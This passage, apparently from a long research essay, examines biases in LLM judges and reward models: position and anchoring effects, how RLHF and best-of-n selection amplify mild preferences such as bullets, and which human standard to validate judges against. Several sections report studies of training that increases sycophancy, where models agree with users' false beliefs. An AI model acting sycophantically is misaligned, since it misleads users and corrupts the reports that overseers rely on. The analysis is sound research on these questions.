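Inconsistency alone would reverse at most 50% of a judge's verdicts when the answers are swapped, the rate expected from guessing. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8%, so it must have been following position much of the time. The Llama and Qwen judges reversed 47.3% and 42.1%, which could be due to inconsistency or position bias. All four judges were open models from before 2025, so the difference from Soumik's results may reflect the models as well as the test.

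Another report of a strong order effect no longer counts as evidence. Soumik cites a finding that eight of nine judges always chose answer A. This finding seems to come from an early version of the JudgeSense benchmark, which always put the correct answer first, so a perfect judge would also have chosen A every time. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, list this fault among the reasons the early version was withdrawn.

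In their new version, Bellibatlu and colleagues measure whether rewording the instructions changes a verdict. They first give the judge the identical prompt twice to see how often it disagrees with itself, then count only the additional disagreement that rewording causes. The same precaution would help in tests of order, since it would show directly how many of the Llama and Qwen reversals were random.

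People also show order effects. Survey researchers have long found that respondents who read a list of options tend to favour those near the top, while respondents who hear the list tend to favour the last ones. One explanation for the first pattern is that people settle for the first option that seems good enough.

People can therefore share judges' bias towards the first answer, although it seems to be much weaker when people compare just two answers side by side. They can look back and forth between the two, whereas a judge receives them one after the other in a single stream of text. Judges are unlikely to have inherited a strong order effect from human raters, because the Arena votes contain almost no position preference for a model to learn, and developers can remove even that by shuffling the order of the training pairs.

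Order can also matter when a judge gives several scores in one reply. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate each summary's coherence and then its consistency with the article. GPT-4's two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for experts' scores on the same qualities. The researchers call this anchoring, after the human tendency to stay too close to a first number. A single overall impression of each summary could also produce a high correlation, so they moved the coherence score to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5. The coherence score's correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.400 when it came first to 0.368 when it came last. This effect is much smaller than one might expect from the near-perfect correlation between GPT-4's scores.

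## Where does a bias enter, and what enlarges it?

A judge's bias can enter at one step and grow at another. Human labels may introduce a mild preference that a later step enlarges. The base model may also have a preference that training on the labels does not remove.

### How a mild preference grows

In the kettle example, raters chose the bulleted version in 60 of 100 pairs that differed only in the bullets, which gave bullets a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, in the reward model's scores. How often the bulleted version is then chosen depends on how developers use the score.

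A judge that samples its choice from the reward model's probabilities picks the bulleted answer 60% of the time, while one that always chooses the higher-scoring answer picks the bulleted one every time.

Developers can also train a chat model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In theory, the best result under that penalty is

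P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × score)

A larger β means that training pushes harder towards high scores. If the chat model used bullets in half its kettle answers before training, the odds of bullets afterwards are exp(0.41β), or about 1.5^β. With β equal to 5, the odds are 7.6 to 1, so 88% of answers have bullets. A simpler method is to have the untrained chat model write four answers and keep the one with the highest score. The chosen answer lacks bullets only if all four do, so it has them 94% of the time.

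| Who or what chooses | Share with bullets |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 60% |
| Judge that follows the model's probabilities | 60% |
| Chat model trained with β = 1 | 60% |
| Chat model trained with β = 5 | 88% |
| Best of four answers | 94% |
| Judge that always picks the higher score | 100% |

Every row below the first comes from the same score difference of 0.41, so the labels alone don't determine how strong the bias becomes.

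The amplification is much smaller when the answers also differ in other ways. If those differences shift the gap between two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, people choose the bulleted answer about 58% of the time, and a judge that always picks the higher score chooses it 66% of the time. Counterfactual pairs remove the other differences, so they show this amplification at its largest. A judge with a very high skew on such pairs may have only a weak preference for the cue, which would seldom decide a comparison between ordinary answers.

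### When does training enlarge a bias?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same exponential formula for any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks. They prove that

Change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the chat model shows the behaviour before training. The average of exp(β × score) is m₁ for answers with the behaviour, m₀ for answers without it, and Z for all answers together. For the kettle answers with β equal to 5, p is 0.5, m₁ is 7.6, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.3. The share of answers with bullets rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

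Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect of a reward depends on how often the chat model used bullets before training. If it had used them in only 1% of its answers, the same training would raise that to about 7%. Two companies could therefore use the same labels and the same reward model and still end up with chat models that use bullets at very different rates.

Stronger training can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and half are honest. Of every 100 flattering answers, 99 score one point below the honest ones and one scores four points above them. With β equal to 1, training slightly reduces the share of flattering answers, to 48%. With β equal to 2, it raises that share to 97%, because the once-rare high-scoring answers now make up most of the output. This could be one reason why sycophancy fell on some measures when Sharma and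 colleagues kept the best of up to 32 answers but rose during reinforcement learning, though nobody has tested that explanation.

Shapira and colleagues also ask when human votes produce a reward that favours agreement with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in each pair. That average can favour one kind of answer while most votes favour the other. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They choose each of nine agreeing answers 60% of the time, but the tenth, which is much worse, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of the votes overall, yet their average score is 0.09 points below the correction's. A count of votes therefore gives the size of a bonus only when the pairs are alike, as the kettle pairs are.

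To test the theory, the researchers used factual questions in which a user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

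This is good evidence that optimisation enlarges whatever the reward model favours, but not that human raters are the source, since no people voted on these answers. Shapira and colleagues call a systematic lean in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". That follows from their assumptions that data is unlimited and that the reward model can fit any set of preferences, but a real reward model learns from limited data and starts from a base model that may already lean one way.

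The same gap affects their proposed remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. For the kettle answers, the equivalent penalty on bullets would be 0.41 points, the same size as the bonus that came from the raters. The chat model would then use bullets as often as it did before training, so any excess it already had would remain.

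### Did the training labels favour the cues?

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the training data for the source of their reward models' biases. From 2,500 of the labelled pairs, they picked out those in which only one answer had a given cue. The structured answer was preferred in 65.5% of such pairs, and the answer with jargon in 54.4%. If nothing else differed, these rates would give a bonus of 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

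The bias towards structure fits the usual account of inheritance, because the labels favoured structure and both the reward models and the people who rated the test pairs chose it in most of those pairs. The bias towards jargon does not fit, because these raters clearly avoided jargon even though the labels slightly favoured it. The reward models chose jargon much more often than the raters did.

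The two kinds of pair may explain part of this difference. Jargon in an ordinary answer often comes with expert knowledge, so a labeller may choose the answer for its content. In the test pairs, the rewriter added jargon to an answer that was complete without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters also notice a cue more when it is the main difference between two answers.

They then calculated how strongly the cues correlated with choices on the test pairs. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. If the version with the cue comes first in half the pairs, people chose it about 44% of the time and the model about 68%. The paper describes the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this ignores the minus sign. On average, people leaned slightly against the cues and the model leaned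 towards them, so the model reversed the human preference rather than enlarging it. The average also hides large differences between cues, since people and the models agreed closely on structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models against each cue, using new labels like those for sycophancy. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length. On structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had matched people before retraining and chose structured answers too rarely afterwards. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

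The retraining shows that new labels can weaken a bias, but this doesn't prove that the old labels caused it.

### Who labelled the data?

People directly judged few of the preferred answers in the training data, though Bharadwaj and colleagues call them "human-chosen". The data come from the Skywork collection, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from public sources (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The table shows how each part got its labels.

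| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | What decided the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about refusals |

Liu and colleagues list people as the annotators of both HelpSteer2 and WildGuardMix, which together make up 17% of the pairs. But WildGuardMix's existing labels recorded only whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preferences with a fixed rule that ranked refusal above compliance if the request was harmful and below it otherwise. Human ratings of helpfulness therefore decided only about 9% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a slightly later version of the collection. If its make-up was similar,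 a random sample of 2,500 pairs would contain about 220 that were decided by such ratings.

The 65.5% for structured answers thus mostly reflects ArmoRM's scoring. For each Magpie question, a Llama model wrote five answers. The one ArmoRM scored highest became the preferred answer, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected answer. This selection can strengthen a small preference. If ArmoRM gives bullets a slight bonus, bulleted answers will be more common among the highest-scored answers and rarer among the lowest-scored, and dropping the middle three removes the closer comparisons.

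ArmoRM's preference for structured answers may have been justified. Nearly two-thirds of the Magpie pairs concern mathematics or programming, where a solution in numbered steps may also be more likely to be right. But ArmoRM also often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a bias in its ratings. They lowered the small model's scores by 0.1 when deciding which pairs to keep. This changed the scores of both answers in a pair equally, so it couldn't change which one was labelled as better.

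OffsetBias works against surface cues, because its rejected answers look well-formed but contain errors.

A reward model trained on Skywork could still inherit a human bias indirectly, if ArmoRM and GPT-4 learned it from people, but we can't tell from the Skywork data whether they did. Skywork is not unusual in relying on models. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier collection of about 700,000 pairs, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels.

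### The same labels on different base models

Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same labels can have different preferences if they are built on different base models, so labels are not the only source of those preferences. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama, by the same developer and with the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

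They measured the difference with lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "family" or "friends"). Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

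They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. When they used another collection and varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap closed only at around 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

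Some reward models by other developers showed a large gap even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this method may also preserve the base model's preferences. Christian and colleagues say that separating the two effects would take further experiments.

The labels were identical, so they can't explain the gap. Developers had already trained both starting models to follow instructions, so the gap could have come from that stage rather than from pretraining. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the versions from before that training gave to agency and communion words, which makes pretraining the more likely source.

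The experiment measures differences between base models, so it would miss any preference they share. For example, if Llama and Gemma both learned to favour bullets from the same kinds of web page, reward models built on them would favour bullets equally. Nobody collected people's answers to the questions, so we also can't say whether "Love" or "Freedom" is closer to what raters would choose.

The method also relies on one-word answers, whereas judges compare whole paragraphs. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested could be used to extend it, because two were built on Gemma and two on Llama, and all four had the same training data. The paper's main results average the four models. Separating them by base model would show whether pretraining also affects biases involving length or vagueness, although the models also differ in size, which could confound the comparison.

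### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the base model and the tuning data separately. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for every combination. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan.

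They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked each model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. The difference between a model's average responses to the two versions gives a score between −1 and 1, which is positive when the model shows the bias that people typically show. Comparing the 32 scores across models shows whether biases are more alike in models with the same base or in models with the same tuning data.

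Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. The silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by tuning data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on shared datasets.

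A score of 0.104 is still close to zero, so models with the same base differed widely. Random seeds accounted for some of this variation. When the researchers retrained each model on its original data and averaged over the seeds, the scores correlated with those of the developers' own versions at only 0.49 and 0.59.

Tuning also matters, since neither model showed much of the bias before it. On a test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, T5 scored −0.03 and OLMo 0.04 before tuning. After each had its original tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. After the swap, most models based on T5 still had positive scores and most based on OLMo still had negative ones. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that tuning brings out. But T5 and OLMo differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so we can't tell from this experiment which of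 these mattered.

This evidence doesn't directly concern judging. The models answered questions about decisions and arguments instead of comparing answers, and their tuning data contained example answers to imitate but no preference labels. The design is useful here because someone could repeat it with preference labels and counterfactual pairs.

### A mild majority and a near-unanimous judge

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) seems at first to show a prompted judge amplifying a bias. The researchers had models write short stories from 20 premises and made 60 pairs. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems at length before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story.

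The judge combined several prompts to Llama and Qwen models. The researchers had selected these prompts for their agreement with human ratings of earlier stories. The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as its choice.

| Pair | People chose the reasoning model | Judge chose the reasoning model |
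|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic setting) or GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) or GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

In the last row, a mild human majority becomes a nearly unanimous choice by the judge. The GPT pairs are compatible with an amplified human preference. If the judge had copied a slight human preference for the reasoning model in every pair, always picking the higher score could produce this result. The DeepSeek pairs look more like a reversed preference, because people leaned towards V3 and the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20.

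The human percentages are also uncertain, and none differs significantly from 50%. Pairs of readers agreed on only 54% of their choices on average, and individual readers chose the reasoning model from 37% to 80% of the time. The judge was more one-sided than even the reader who chose the reasoning model most often.

Shorter sentences may explain part of the result for the GPT pairs. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. People tended to prefer the reasoning model more when its sentences were shorter than the other model's, and the judge gave stories with shorter sentences higher scores for most qualities. Sentence length could be a cue that affects both people and the judge, but affects the judge more. It can't explain the result for the DeepSeek pairs, in which average sentence length was almost the same.

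Familiarity doesn't explain the judge's preference either. The reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs when the researchers measured it with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge. If the judge had favoured familiar text, it should have tended to prefer the other story.

The experiment doesn't show where the preference comes from. The researchers didn't vary the judge models' preference data or compare the judges with their base models. They also included several human-rated stories from an older and more uneven set as examples in each prompt. Those examples might have taught the judge to reward a polish that nearly all the reasoning models' stories had, in which case the bias came from the prompt rather than from training. Running the same judge without the examples would test this.

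### An experiment to separate the routes

Comparing two reward models trained on different labels would show whether the labels caused a bias, but not whether the raters had it themselves. To separate all the routes by which a bias can enter, researchers would need more control over how the cue gets into the labels. If the cue were bullet points, for example, they could prepare three sets of training pairs.

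- **Ordinary answers:** people vote on answers as chat models wrote them, so bullets may go with better content.
- **Bullets assigned before the vote:** researchers toss a coin to decide which answer in each pair gets bullets, then people vote. Any link between bullets and votes now reflects the raters' own reaction.
- **Bullets assigned after the vote:** researchers take the answers and votes from the previous set and toss the coin again. The votes stay the same but no longer have any link to bullets.

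They would train reward models on each set, starting from at least two base models that had not had any instruction training. They would also have a language model vote on the same pairs and train more reward models on its votes. All the reward models would then choose between the same counterfactual pairs, and people from the same pool as the original raters would vote on those pairs.

| Result on the counterfactual pairs | Likely source of the bias |
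|---|---|
| Stronger with bullets assigned before the vote than after it | Inherited from the raters |
| Stronger with ordinary answers than with bullets assigned before the vote | Bullets that went with better content |
| Stronger with a model's votes than with people's votes | The labelling model |
| Still present with bullets assigned after the vote | The base model |

The last row would show a preference that all the base models share, which Christian and colleagues' comparison would miss. To see how much of a bias comes from always picking the higher score, the researchers would record the reward models' probabilities as well as their choices.

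To test prompted judges, the researchers would need another stage. They would train a chat model against each reward model, once with a low β and once with a high one, and then ask each resulting model to judge the same pairs under several prompts. If the judge's bias changed with the reward model, it would have passed from the labels through training, but if it changed only with the prompt, the labels would not be the cause.

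Distinguishing a 60% skew from a 50% one would take roughly 400 test pairs per reward model. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest repeating every training run with several random seeds. Training would cost little with models as small as Christian and colleagues used, at two or three billion parameters, and most of the money would go on human votes. With far fewer than 100,000 pairs in each training set, the base model's preferences might persist regardless of the labels, and the experiment would then understate how much judges inherit from people.

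## Is a bias that people share still an error?

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human votes. If the voters have a bias, a judge that shares it scores higher. Suppose a crowd votes on 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one correct answer, but in 20 pairs the crowd picks the wrong answer because it is longer. The table compares four imaginary judges on these pairs.

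| Judge | Agreement with the crowd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every vote | 100% | 80% |
| Avoids half of the crowd's mistakes and makes no others | 90% | 90% |
| Ignores length, but errs at random on a tenth of pairs | 74% | 90% |
| Makes no mistakes | 80% | 100% |

A developer who chose by agreement would take the least accurate judge. The two judges with 90% accuracy differ by 16 points in agreement, only because one shares some of the crowd's mistakes and the other mostly makes its own. If e is the share of pairs that the crowd gets wrong, and b is the judge's accuracy on those pairs, then

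Accuracy − agreement = e × (2b − 1)

A judge's agreement with the crowd overstates its accuracy whenever the judge repeats more than half of the crowd's mistakes. Votes alone aren't enough to measure that share, because finding the crowd's mistakes requires knowing the correct answers.

Collecting more votes doesn't help either, because extra votes cancel out random mistakes but not a mistake that most voters share. If each voter has a 60% chance of wrongly choosing the longer answer in each of those 20 pairs, a majority of three gets a pair wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 gets it wrong about 98% of the time.

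In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether 102 pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. Their agreement was almost perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.902), but their accuracy was only 91.3%. They recognised every matching pair but failed to reject about 17% of the others, so all their errors were false matches.

### Should developers correct a judge towards people?

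*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* advises correcting a judge towards the human preference, not towards indifference. This matters most when the judge's preferences are already close to people's. Suppose people choose a bulleted answer over an equivalent one without bullets 60% of the time, and a judge does so 65% of the time. Removing the judge's preference for bullets would bring it down to 50% and widen the gap from five points to ten.

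This is good advice when the answers are meant to please or help the people who vote. Matching human votes can also take few labels. Bridge adjusted judges' verdicts using between 20 and 320 human-labelled examples, and the adjusted verdicts predicted other human votes better than the raw ones did.

On the 100 pairs above, however, the same correction would raise the faultless judge's agreement from 80% to 100% and lower its accuracy from 100% to 80%. A bias that everyone shares is therefore still an error if the votes are evidence about something else, such as which answer is true, but not if being preferred is what makes an answer better.

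The Bridge paper leaves this choice to the user, who can take individual votes, a consensus or some other reference as the standard. It acknowledges that reliable human standards are becoming harder to obtain as tasks get more sophisticated. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) rejects human judgment as a gold standard, partly because people defer to authority and overlook misinformation.

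### Votes without a settled preference

Even on matters of taste, a vote may not express a preference that the voter holds. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people give nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people also give non-attitudes when they label data for training models.

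Four tests have been proposed for whether a rater has a stable view. Researchers can ask about the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of presentation, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value. A rater with a settled preference should give consistent answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repetition test to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

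The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. When the same person rated two requests with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to identical exchanges. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as failures to read or understand the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most human votes are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many votes reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference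 worth learning from.

Inconsistent votes did not average out in PluriHarms, because the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, though removing raters at random would probably have changed some of those verdicts too. The link between consistency and severity may also be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

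Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a judge's high agreement with non-attitudes is "meaningless". But if votes between two answers were random, no judge could agree with them more than about half the time. High agreement is possible only if the votes follow some pattern that the judge shares, such as a reaction to wording, so unstable votes are most misleading when they are not random.

The tests can also miss a stable bias. A person who always prefers the longer answer will choose it again next week, whichever answer comes first. Rewording would reveal the bias only if the two versions differed in length, which would make them a counterfactual pair. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid preference.

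### Crowd workers, experts and models on planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how different raters respond to known mistakes. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited the answers where necessary. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors of varying severity, and others contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

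The raters were 377 crowd workers, two models (GPT-4 and Claude-1), and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The table gives Elo ratings for five of the 12 kinds of answer. All ratings start at 1,000, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% in a direct comparison, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
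|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts and both models rated the short correct answers higher. Using the crowd's ratings as the standard would therefore count the models' correct judgments here as errors.

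When the errors were minor, the models and the crowd both preferred the long, flawed answer to the short, correct one, while the experts rated the two about equally. Validating the models against the experts would therefore reveal this bias, but validating them against the crowd would not. The experts also strongly preferred ungrammatical answers without factual errors to fluent answers with major ones. Both models preferred the fluent answers, and the crowd had almost no preference.

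The expert ratings are imprecise because the experts made only 200 comparisons, while the full set has 5,280. Each kind of answer appeared in about 33 of the 200, so even the experts' 137-point preference for short correct answers over long ones with major errors could be partly chance. The preference for length may also reflect the task, since the models' prompt mentioned level of detail. Both models are long out of date, so these ratings are better evidence about the choice of human standard than about current judges.

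Wu and Aji then had the crowd, the experts and GPT-4 rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers at 1158 and the long ones with several minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier preference. The crowd still favoured the flawed answers, by 1036 to 963. GPT-4 had apparently detected many of the errors, but length outweighed them in its overall verdict. The crowd workers seem to have missed them, much as Hosking and colleagues' workers missed errors in assertive answers.

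The crowd barely agreed with the experts on individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.08. Neither group's agreement with either model exceeded 0.14, but the two models' agreement with each other reached 0.51. These figures include ties, which people chose more often than the models did. "Agreement with people" can therefore mean very different things depending on which people a developer asks.

### Predicting a group's opinion

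When the standard is what a group thinks, a model can sometimes estimate it better than one of the group's own members. *From Fallback to Frontline* defines the target as the group's average judgment, such as the share of women who would call an online comment toxic. Suppose the true share is 70%. One woman's yes-or-no vote counts as 100% or 0%, so its average squared error is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

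A model that estimates 80% has a squared error of only 0.01. The woman knows her own opinion better than the model does, but her opinion alone is a poor estimate of the group's.

The researchers tested this on 120 comments. They established the true shares from at least 50 votes per comment from women and from men, and about 15 from non-binary people. Then they asked models and separate groups of people to estimate those shares. One model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's votes. That is a low standard, since the average of four votes in the example above would typically be wrong by about 23 percentage points.

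People were still better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, models were generally less accurate for smaller or more specific groups. The paper also notes that some decisions are legitimate only if the affected people take part, however accurate the predictions are.

A model that is accurate in this sense reproduces the group's biases. On the 20 pairs where the crowd prefers a wrong answer because it is longer, a model that predicted the crowd perfectly would choose the wrong answer every time. Developers can use such a prediction to learn how people will receive an answer, but not whether it is correct. Models can confuse predicting people's judgments with making their own. When the researchers turned on models' reasoning modes, some estimates got worse, apparently because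 the models began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how many people would object.

### What each standard would expose

The choice of standard determines which of a judge's biases show up as errors.

| Standard | Biases it can expose | Biases it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes | Differences from typical voters, over many pairs | Biases most voters share |
| Crowd majority | Biases the crowd lacks, such as a habit of answering "no" | Liking for long or confident answers whose errors the crowd misses |
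| Experts | Liking for fluent or detailed answers with errors that experts notice | Habits common in the profession |
| Considered judgment | Reactions that people withdraw after reflection | Biases that survive reflection |
| Checkable truth | Any cue that leads to wrong verdicts, even if everyone reacts to it | Biases about tone, layout or taste |

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on whether it is compared with single ratings or with an average. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores agreed better with the average of three human ratings than the human ratings agreed with one another. The paper attributes this to averaging, which smooths out individual noise. The result doesn't show that the judge was better than a person, because the paper didn't compare each person's ratings with the average of the others'.

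A majority can also hide reasonable disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many items have no single correct rating, because the criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. In its experiments, reducing several ratings to one label, as is usual, sometimes led to choosing a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by other methods.

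When there is no correct answer to check, people's considered judgment comes closest to settling whether a shared reaction is an error. A researcher could show a voter both kettle answers, point out that only the bullets differ, and ask whether she still wants her preference to count. If she says the list is easier to follow with a kettle in her hand, a judge that shares her preference is doing what she wants. If she says the bullets only made the answer look more thorough, she is calling her own vote a mistake. Wu and Aji made their crowd workers wait 20 seconds before voting, but a voter can wait without learning what she is reacting to.

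Checking a judge against known correct answers reveals more about its biases when researchers also separate the pairs by cue. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 50 of the 100 pairs and the shorter one in the rest. The judge that copies the crowd is right in all of the first 50 but in only 30 of the second, because all 20 of its mistakes come from choosing a longer answer. Researchers can tell from its overall accuracy of 80% that it makes mistakes, but they need the gap between 100% and 60% to trace those mistakes to length.
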